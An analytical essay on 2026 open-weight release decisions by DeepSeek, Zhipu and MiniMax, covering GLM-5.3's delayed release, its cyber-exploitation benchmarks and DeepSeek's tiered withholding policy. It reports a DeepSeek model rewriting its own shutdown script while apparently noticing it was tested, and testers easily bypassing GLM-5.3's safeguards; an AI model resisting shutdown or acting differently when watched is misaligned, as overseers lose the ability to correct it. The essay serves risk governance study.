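All of this depends on a leaked text that Liang and DeepSeek had not confirmed when it circulated, as both the Gelonghui copy and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* warn. But its substance is probably right. Two days after the meeting, and well before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. According to ChinaTalk's *The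 DeepSeek Thesis*, he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, a reaction that would be unlikely if the text were forged.

The exact words are less certain. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, annotated an English version of the copy edited by Tencent's technology news site. In that version, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession by DeepSeek. Wu suspected a transcription error because Liang insists on open-sourcing several times elsewhere. The Gelonghui copy supports this suspicion, as it omits the "not" at the same point. Because the copies differ on a word that reverses the meaning, it would be unwise to put much weight on the exact force of 可能.

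### Liang's reasons in 2026

Liang still cited talent as a reason for openness, telling the investors that keeping the team stable was DeepSeek's only core interest and that giving models away made employees proud and held them together. He also said the company's vision required open source. He wanted other companies to run DeepSeek's models, and offered to help even rivals such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce its results.

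Liang's newer argument was that openness improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. He expected AI to become so large a part of the economy that no company could keep it for itself. He thought a company that tried would meet resistance and lose to a competitor content with a smaller share. He therefore saw restraint as a strategy, and open-sourcing as one form of it.

His only condition was financial. He said openness would not hurt DeepSeek's business as long as the company was content to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, but that if it wanted a hundredfold profit, other companies could run the same weights and undercut it.

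Liang also promised that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while running a better one itself, and said that the downloadable and hosted versions were the same. This promise would rule out one of the milder ways of handling a dangerous model, hosting the full version with safeguards and releasing a less capable one.

### Does safety appear as a reason to stop?

Liang did not cite safety in either text as a reason to stop releasing open models. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. ChinaTalk later analyzed the leaked minutes and found that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in four hours of discussion. The biggest risk Liang named to investors was that his staff might leave.

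Liang came close to the subject when he described a future model that could do its own research and build its successor. Whether to publish the weights of such a model would be among the hardest release decisions. He argued that other companies have difficulty running open weights as cheaply as DeepSeek does, but this is a point about competition. It doesn't address misuse, because someone planning an attack needs only one working copy and doesn't have to serve millions of users cheaply.

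His company was also behind American developers when he spoke. His estimates of the gap ranged from six months to two years, and he hoped to cut it to three or six months. The decision to publish gets harder as the gap closes, and he did not tell the investors whether a smaller gap would change his view.

Before December 2026, Liang's statements contained no condition for withholding model weights. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's researchers were ignoring severe risks. The investors mostly asked about revenue, chips and the route to AGI, and a founder raising money has little reason to volunteer when he would hold back a product.

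### Tang Jie's case for openness

Tang cited safety as an argument for openness. His announcement on X late on 13 June 2026 was headed "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Zhipu did not release the weights until 16 June, when it promised "technical access without borders" on the model's download page, Forkast reported.

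The timing explains much of the language. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce had restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Customers abroad had just seen that they could lose a hosted service through no fault of their own, whereas nobody can take back weights they have already downloaded. That permanence is an advantage of open release, but it also makes publishing a dangerous model so serious.

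The first half of Tang's heading is about a single model, and Zhipu made it true three days later. The second half is a general principle, that frontier intelligence belongs to everyone. Tang stated it without exceptions, and it is hard to see how Zhipu could withhold a frontier model under it. But a slogan on X is unlikely to list exceptions, and Tang did not say there what Zhipu would do with its next model.

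He gave a fuller argument in an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. People who hold this view usually argue that many independent researchers find flaws faster than a small team does. When Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 security specialists made a more practical version of the argument in an open letter, saying that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway.

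The argument is strongest when finding a flaw leads to fixing it. If researchers use an open model to find a security hole in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it for everyone. But if they find that the model itself gives real help with a pathogen, they can warn people but can't remove that ability from copies already in circulation. Broad participation would help most with that danger before release, for example if outside experts had early access. The Next Web wrote that there was no clear empirical answer yet on whether openness or restriction was riskier. That seems right for models in general, though developers still have to decide whether to release each one openly.

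The memo was probably the letter titled 巨浪已来 ("The great wave has arrived"), which Tang sent to staff on 11 July 2026. In it he set out a two-year research plan with four technical priorities. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) translates the last as "extreme safety governance". Tang also wrote that the stronger a model's abilities, the firmer its safety constraints must be, according to National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026). He planned to put resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's decisions from its internal workings.

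Tang's sentence about firmer constraints is the closest that either he or Liang is reported to have come to a rule that tightens with risk. It could even imply a limit on publication, since a constraint isn't firm if anyone who downloads the model can remove it through training. The reports of the letter don't show Tang drawing that conclusion. The research could help Zhipu recognise a dangerous model, but he did not commit the company to keeping such a model private.

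Tang's principle that frontier intelligence belongs to everyone is also hard to reconcile with Zhipu's promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded the company's own thresholds.

### Yan Junjie's shares and Beijing's role

The day before Tang's letter, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, wrote to his staff that he would take no salary until the company reached AGI and would give 1% of its shares to support the open-source community. That stake was worth about HK$840 million at MiniMax's market value that weekend. The pledge is better evidence of sincerity than a post on X, because it costs him money. But it would fund the community's work without obliging MiniMax to publish any future model or to say which ones it would withhold.

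The government could stop founders from publishing models they sincerely intend to release, possibly for reasons that have little to do with safety. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced domestic models, and Asia Society thought the consensus on open weights might be less durable than the labs believed.

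### Why an intention is not a rule

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could keep open-sourcing for the long term, and then added that it planned (打算) to do so. In saying so, he more or less acknowledged that he was describing a current intention rather than a rule. A rule would commit DeepSeek to act in a certain way if something specific happened, and outsiders could later judge whether it had done so.

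Liang said that DeepSeek's vision, which required open source, had never been written down and that employees might each understand it differently. He also said that he made decisions by seeking consensus and did not settle everything himself. An outsider who wanted to hold DeepSeek to its vision would therefore have no text to cite and could not assume that Liang's own view would prevail.

The moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details or share recordings of the meeting. It would be strange to treat remarks made under those terms as a public pledge, although investors might reasonably expect Liang to remember them.

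Liang's "probably" is a weak promise of openness, because he could keep the next model closed for any reason without breaking it. For safety, however, the hedge is an improvement on the 2024 answer. A developer that promises to publish every model can't also promise to withhold dangerous ones, unless it is sure it will never build one. The 2024 answer came close to promising to publish every model, though "change to closed source" could refer to the company's general strategy, in which case withholding a single model would not break the promise. The 2026 wording allows for a condition under which a model would be withheld, but doesn't include one.

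In August 2026, two months after Tang's post, Zhipu announced its two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights. On 3 December, a little over six months after Liang's meeting with investors, DeepSeek published a policy with an explicit condition for withholding weights.

Both steps were more cautious than the founders' statements suggested. But neither man clearly broke his word, since Zhipu announced a delay, not a refusal, and Liang had said only "probably". The statements were so loose that the companies could have done almost anything next without contradicting them, including publishing a dangerous model immediately.

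## Why did Zhipu hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks?

Zhipu said it held back the weights because GLM-5.3 had become better at hacking than the company expected, and it wanted security specialists to test the model before anyone could download it. Zhipu launched the model on 14 August 2026, announced the length of the delay that day, and published the weights two weeks later. It does not appear to have published the test results.

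### From launch to release

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular kinds of task. Zhipu wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the model card on the weights' download page, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it did more of this training.

The surprise was probably only partial, because Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the training rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them, which Zhipu had not intended.

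Zhipu wrote in its launch post that such abilities help defenders but "create clear dual-use risks", as Wired reported in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Selected security partners would therefore evaluate the model first in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu would complete its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards before the public release.

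Zhipu delayed releasing the weights, but some customers could use the hosted service from the start. On launch day, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* described the model as available through Zhipu's coding subscription. Zhipu planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through what it called a "trusted access" programme.

The arrangement resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had given vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) by itself. But Anthropic did not publish the weights afterwards, so it could still decide who used the model.

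The GLM-5.3 weights most likely appeared on 28 August, the date given in *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. A post by the Italian company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives 25 August. The later date fits better with the DeepLearning.AI article, which said the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, were already out while those of GLM-5.3 were still due. KIberblick dates the Flash release to 27 August.

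### What do the scores measure?

Zhipu published the model's results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks built from real flaws in 188 software projects. An earlier post, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), explained that these flaws are already known, although news reports described the benchmark as a test of finding vulnerabilities. The model has to write an input that triggers a given flaw and makes the program fail in a way that a monitoring tool can detect.

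The benchmark's difficulty depends heavily on how much information the model gets. In the original paper, an older model succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Zhipu's footnotes do not specify how much information its model got, so its score is harder to compare with results from elsewhere.

ExploitBench tests a later stage of an attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for 16 capabilities that an attacker might gain from them. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is the average share of these capabilities it gained, not the share of cases in which it took full control. For example, NIST reported a score of 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Yet according to the DeepLearning.AI article, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome,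 on any of the 41 tasks.

The third benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 attack-development tasks that involve ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Zhipu counted how many a model solved within two and six hours, adjusting the times for each model's usual output speed. Its model card gives these results:

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved (2 h / 6 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
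| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 / 70 |
| Fable 5 "(w/ fallback)" | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 / 293 |

The Anthropic model in this comparison is Fable 5 in Zhipu's table and Axios's coverage, but Reuters and DeepLearning.AI attribute the same scores to Mythos 5. According to Reuters, Mythos is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. The difference could matter because a model with safeguards may refuse some of the tasks and score below its real ability. Zhipu does not explain in its footnotes what "fallback" means or where the Anthropic scores came from.

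The exploitation scores are a stronger reason for delay than the CyberGym score. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 was only 4.5 percentage points ahead of Kimi K3, which people could already download. On ExploitBench, it was 22 points ahead. Publishing GLM-5.3 would therefore add fairly little to an attacker's ability to trigger known flaws, but considerably more to their ability to turn those flaws into attacks. The leading closed models were still far ahead of GLM-5.3 on exploitation.

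Outside testers later found a similar jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

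### What did the two weeks of testing find?

Zhipu's model card gives benchmark scores, test settings and instructions for running the model. It contains no results from the safety evaluation, no pass mark and no account of changes to the weights. The cybersecurity scores are the same as those Zhipu announced on 14 August. Outsiders can't tell from the card whether Zhipu made the model safer without running the benchmarks again or published the weights it already had.

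More is known about the partners' work on other people's software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It reports that their trials found 2,436 flaws across 269 software projects. But Zhipu announced more than 2,400 on launch day, so the partners must have done most of this work before the two weeks began.

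The trials were good evidence that Zhipu's models could find flaws, which is the source of the danger. But they also left open the questions that matter for release: whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help an attacker, and whether its refusals would survive retraining by someone who had the weights.

Zhipu described its safeguards in general terms. Reuters reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing. The "trusted access" programme has the same limitation, because people can run the model privately without Zhipu's verification.

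Zhipu acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios. Any benefit from the two-week delay therefore had to come from changes to the weights or from work by defenders before the release.

If Zhipu changed the weights during the delay, the changes did not make the safeguards strong. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the released model for Anthropic and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. But the bypass rates are high even without the comparison. Fasano and colleagues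 did not report how the model behaved before the delay, so Zhipu could have improved it and still ended up with weak safeguards.

Two weeks could also have helped defenders by giving software makers time to fix flaws before attackers had the model. When noze read Zhipu's public register on 18 August, only 53 of the 2,436 findings had been disclosed, and the rest were still under embargo. The register listed 1,097 of the findings as critical or high. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so the ten days to 28 August were unlikely to be enough for most of these. People who downloaded the weights could then use a similar tool to look for the same flaws. Zhipu does not appear to have said how many flaws its partners had helped to fix by 28 August.

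### The new licence

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license but gave GLM-5.3 its own license, which is close to the MIT text and lets people use, change, retrain, share and sell the model. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the main exception, which applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above US$10 billion over any consecutive twelve months, the company must pass a Zhipu security review before using the model commercially.

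A company is in this business if it lets others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, as noze explains. The licence's definition excludes companies that build the model into specific features of a product, or that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Zhipu decides the scope and method of the review, but must do so "reasonably". The English text does not define "affiliates", which Brand and Lambert think adds uncertainty for companies that want to adopt the model.

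Such a review could have some safety value, because the largest cloud companies serve many customers and Zhipu could ask them to screen requests and cut off attackers. But the clause doesn't require them to do this, and no review is needed for a smaller host with no safeguards or a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines.

The review is a poor substitute for a withholding condition because it depends on the size of the company using the model rather than on how dangerous the model is. It also takes effect only after Zhipu has published the weights. GLM-5.3-Flash lacks even this restriction because Zhipu released it under the ordinary MIT license.

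The clause may have more to do with business than with safety. Brand and Lambert describe it as part of a trend among leading Chinese developers. Moonshot requires commercial agreements from companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service, and MiniMax requires them for M3 above a revenue threshold. Zhipu asks for a security review instead, but a review would also give Zhipu some influence over the largest companies that might compete with its hosted service.

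### Caution, publicity or too little too late?

Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, gave the most favourable reading of the delay. He told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. He thought it showed that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated". The precedent is important because Zhipu publicly accepted that a model's abilities could be a reason to wait. Wagner's claim about sophistication is harder to judge because Zhipu has not disclosed how it tested the model or what it changed.

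The delay was also useful publicity, because saying a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately advertises its ability. Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 directly with Anthropic's restricted models. At the same time, it launched a code-scanning service called OpenVuln and announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects. For two weeks it could also sell access to GLM-5.3 without competition from other companies hosting the same weights.

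Zhipu's safety concern may still have been sincere. Companies often have more than one reason for a decision, and outside testers' later findings were consistent with Zhipu's worry. KIberblick thought the real news was that a developer that usually favours fast releases had delayed one at all because of cyber abilities. But Zhipu gave up little by waiting, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution meant not releasing a model at all.

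Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more worried about what would follow. In a post on 17 August that linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In *The Defender's Window*, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own model as a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. He wanted organisations to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers reached them. OpenAI sells models for this work, but the advice is still sensible. If Brockman is right, the value of a delay depends mainly on what defenders do with it, and two weeks is a short time for organisations that have barely started.

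Publishing the weights also benefited defenders, because companies can use GLM-5.3 to examine confidential code on their own machines, without a provider that might refuse the request. KIberblick also argued that the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. Even a heavily compressed copy of the model takes up 217 GB, and someone with the hardware to run it could already have paid for access to a commercial model. This argument is fair on cost but less convincing on control, since KIberblick itself notes that no provider can block a person who hosts the model.

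The feared wave of attacks had not become visible by early October. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, saw no serious attack publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately. The concern is easier to understand given that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners (Blanco, 2026).

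### Could GLM-5.3 have failed?

"We will release the weights in two weeks after launch," Zhipu wrote on 14 August, as quoted by noze. It set the date before its partners had finished their evaluation and named no result that would change it. Reuters made the plan sound slightly more conditional, reporting that Zhipu would release the model after completing its assessments and strengthening its safeguards. But Zhipu could do both whatever the assessments found, and even if the safeguards were still too weak.

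Zhipu withheld the weights for those two weeks and gave a reason related to danger, but it had no condition that the model had to meet before release. If a partner had found something alarming, Zhipu might well have postponed the release again. It would have had to decide without a published safety framework and under pressure from users it had already promised a date.

A real condition for release could have been simple. Zhipu could have promised to keep the weights until software makers had fixed the critical flaws in its register, or until testers who were free to retrain the model could no longer get serious help with an attack. The second test might have kept GLM-5.3 private indefinitely, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past its safeguards without retraining it. Zhipu might reasonably have rejected such a strict test because of the model's value to defenders, but it could then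 have stated how much risk it would accept. It also did not commit to delaying a later model that proved better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

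## When would DeepSeek withhold weights under its December 2026 policy?

DeepSeek has said it will keep a model's weights private if the model matches the leading closed models in any of four risk areas, unless DeepSeek's own analysis shows a recorded safety margin. The margin is the distance between the model's remaining risk and a red line, the level of risk DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. If a model only matches the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may publish the weights once an internal committee approves. DeepSeek will not release a model at any level of ability if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

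These rules are in a 12-page policy summary that DeepSeek published in the Transparency Center on its website on 3 December 2026. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), by the technology site Zhidx (智东西). DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework for assessing and managing the risks of its own models, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company titled the document a summary, so it presumably uses a longer text that outsiders can't read.

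### Four risk areas and three questions

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai that DeepSeek worries AI lets people who used to lack the skill carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, for example by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale.

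DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Its list of behaviours includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), a report in the Beijing News (新京报). The list also includes building or improving AI models without human direction. Liang had described a model of that kind to investors in May without mentioning its dangers.

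DeepSeek tests each model in all four areas. It first assesses what the model can do, then whether the model tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in the planned form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to.

The question about tendencies matters less for open weights than for a hosted service, because users can train away a model's reluctance to help with an attack. Tendencies still matter for loss of control, because many people who download a model will run it unchanged. But tendencies are hard to measure. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a DeepSeek model rewrote its own shutdown script, but it often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, so Concordia AI advised caution about those results. If a model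 behaves differently when it notices a test, DeepSeek's answer to the second question could be wrong in either direction.

### Separate approval for weights

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek approves hosted access and open-weight release separately, so a model cleared for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download. This removes the doubt about the word "deploy" in the Seoul commitments. It also lets DeepSeek sell access to a model while withholding its weights, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's promise in May not to run a better model than the one DeepSeek published.

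Before it publishes weights, DeepSeek tests the model again with the filters on its servers switched off. Liu reported that the company does this in all four areas for every model it plans to open.

In Concordia AI's tests, jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Turning on the filters improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest improvement on biological risks. The rule matters because, if DeepSeek had tested the model only with filters, it would have overestimated the safety of a downloaded copy most on biological risks, where a mistake could be worst.

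Testing a model with its filters off doesn't reproduce everything a hostile user could do, such as retraining it for dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested a model retrained this way before it published gpt-oss, but no coverage of DeepSeek's policy mentions such tests. DeepSeek could add them without changing anything else in the policy.

The policy describes three layers of safeguards, but only the first stays with the model after someone downloads it. In the first, DeepSeek filters the training data and trains the model to behave safely. The second is the filters on its servers. The third, for open-weight releases, is mostly documentation and monitoring. Zhidx lists a model card, a technical report where appropriate, license and acceptable-use terms covering the four kinds of harm, and monitoring of news and research about released models. Monitoring could reveal a mistake only after release. The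 standard MIT license doesn't restrict how people use the software, so any such restriction would have to come from separate terms.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest downloadable models and with the world's leading models offered through a controlled interface. The Beijing News reported that the company makes these comparisons area by area and ignores overall rankings. That seems sensible, because a model with an unremarkable average could still be the best available for one kind of attack.

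| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
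| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses current research to judge how close the model's remaining risk is to an unacceptable level. It takes the red-line categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

Some of the L2 requirements are fairly weak. DeepSeek has to consider a staged release but doesn't have to carry one out, and it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release but doesn't require them. But it can't publish L2 weights without committee approval.

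L1 is close to ordinary release. DeepSeek still tests the model and can decide the risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't need the committee or a red-line analysis.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model, or removing the dangerous abilities, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report by the news site Ifeng (凤凰网). A pause protects people only while it lasts, and the policy as reported sets no condition for ending one. Removing an ability could be the best option for open weights if it works, because users would have to teach the model that ability again. Training the model to refuse would leave the ability in place. DeepSeek would need to test the removal by trying to train the ability back in.

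### A worked example

The reported policy names no benchmark, so the cases below only illustrate how its tiers could work. They use cybersecurity scores from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model card, which lists open and closed models together.

In early August 2026, a hypothetical DeepSeek model that scored 50 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning browser flaws into attacks, would have been L2, and its weights would have needed committee approval. At that time, the best score for a downloadable model in Zhipu's table was Kimi K3's 32.2, while the leading closed models had 76.5 and 78.0. In late August, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scores 54.4, so the DeepSeek model would have become L1 without any change to it.

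A real model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, would have changed level in a similar way. DeepSeek released it as open weights on 13 August, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). It scored 83.3% on CyberGym in Zhipu's table, against 80.0% for Kimi K3. By that test, it would have been L2 on the day of release and L1 about two weeks later, when GLM-5.3 came out with 84.5%.

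| Model | Test | Score | Best open-weight rival | Leading closed models | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model, early August | ExploitBench | 50 | 32.2 | 76.5 and 78.0 | L2 |
| The same model, after GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 50 | 54.4 | 76.5 and 78.0 | L1 |
| V4 Pro 0813, at release | CyberGym | 83.3 | 80.0 | 83.6 and 83.8 | L2 |
| V4 Pro 0813, after GLM-5.3 | CyberGym | 83.3 | 84.5 | 83.6 and 83.8 | L1 |
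| GLM-5.3, before release | CyberGym | 84.5 | 83.3 | 83.6 and 83.8 | L3 |
| GLM-5.3, before release | ExploitBench | 54.4 | 32.2 | 76.5 and 78.0 | L2 |

A rival's release can therefore loosen DeepSeek's condition. This effect is limited because an L1 model can never be the most capable open-weight model in its risk area, so another developer has to release its model first. But that developer may have been much less careful than DeepSeek would have been.

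The last two rows show that the choice of test can also decide the tier. If DeepSeek's rules had applied to GLM-5.3, CyberGym would have put it in L3, and releasing its weights would have required a recorded safety margin. ExploitBench would have put it in L2, where only the L2 conditions applied. A developer that wanted to publish the weights could reasonably defend using ExploitBench, since it measures a later and more dangerous stage of an attack.

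The L3 result also depends on a lead that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 beat the best closed model on CyberGym by 0.7 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Zhipu reported a single run. Treating the tasks as independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507), or roughly 0.9 points, which is larger than the lead.

DeepSeek could address both problems by assigning the highest tier that any credible test supports and treating near-ties as ties. This would send some harmless models to the committee, but that seems a minor drawback compared with an irreversible release based on ten tasks.

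Comparisons with closed models are biased towards caution. If DeepSeek compares its own unfiltered model with a closed one whose safeguards lower its score, DeepSeek's model will reach L3 sooner than it would in a like-for-like test.

### Who decides?

A new AI ethics committee makes the decision on L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts have no guaranteed seat, but the committee can invite them when necessary.

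ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek also requires the teams that run safety evaluations to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This is one of the better parts of the policy, because evaluators who answer to the person in charge of a launch have a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

The committee is less independent. It both implements and supervises the policy, as National Business Daily noted, so it partly supervises its own work. Some of its members come from teams that presumably want products to launch on time. If DeepSeek appointed the minimum of seven people, one from each group, the safety team would have one seat.

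That seat could be enough if every member had a veto, but not if a simple majority decided. The coverage mentions no voting rule. Liu doubted whether AI companies would strictly enforce safety promises they wrote for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's committee would face that conflict most sharply over an L3 model, because it would probably be the company's best product yet.

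### How much does the L3 rule bind?

Under the L3 rule, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis supports release, so it should withhold them if the analysis is inconclusive. Zhipu, by contrast, announced a release date for GLM-5.3 before its partners had finished testing.

Reports word the policy's safety margin requirement differently, which affects how strict it is. Zhidx and Ifeng both describe a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally (经内部记录的安全裕度), and neither gives a minimum size. Yicai Global and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) both call for a "sufficient" margin. The two Chinese reports match each other so closely that they are probably nearer to DeepSeek's own text. Read literally, that text would allow even a very thin margin, though the committee could still refuse release and the term "safety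 margin" suggests more than a trivial distance.

DeepSeek has published no numerical threshold for withholding weights. It relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, according to ChinaTechNews. One fair argument for this, which Meta also made in 2025, is that the science may not be ready for firm numbers. A bad number could be worse than none if developers trained their models to score just below it. But two competent experts could record quite different margins from the same test results, and the experts here work for DeepSeek, which wants to release the model.

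DeepSeek requires its experts to record each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the model's "marginal" and "cumulative" contributions to the risk. The uncertainty should matter a great deal for the L3 rule, because if the experts place a model slightly below a red line but could be wrong by more than that distance, the model may already be over the line. The reported policy only requires DeepSeek to record the margin and the uncertainty, whereas a stricter rule would also require the margin to be larger.

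An internal record is still useful. Yicai Global describes it as written and traceable, so the people who approve a release know that someone could later find out what they knew. A regulator or court might ask for it after an accident. The public probably won't see it, because DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses.

DeepSeek promises to include a statement in the model card with each release, confirming that it assessed the model under the policy and naming the risk areas it covered. It will also summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for the release. A good statement would let outside researchers challenge a weak argument for release, but if the weights are open, they could do so only after it was too late to withhold them.

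Outsiders might also learn about some of the models whose weights DeepSeek withholds. The company promises a model card for every general-purpose release, so a model that it hosted without publishing the weights would be easy to notice. But a model that it judged too dangerous even to host could stay secret.

No report of the policy describes an outside assessment as compulsory before an L3 model is released. DeepSeek has shown that it can arrange one. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813 for a fee agreed in advance, and had no power to review, revise or veto the findings. Making such an assessment compulsory would strengthen the L3 rule more than a numerical threshold would, provided the evaluators had the weights. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 through an API, so it couldn't retrain the model in the way a hostile user with the weights could.

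### Should a rival's release change the answer?

DeepSeek says in the policy that it remains committed to open weights. According to Zhidx, it argues that publishing them speeds up research, supports economic innovation and lets outsiders examine how a model behaves. Organisations can run the model on their own machines and keep their data there. They can also adapt it for defence, which makes everyone less dependent on a few closed systems that might fail. DeepSeek says it aims to manage the risks of release while preserving these benefits, and it does not regard openness itself as a risk.

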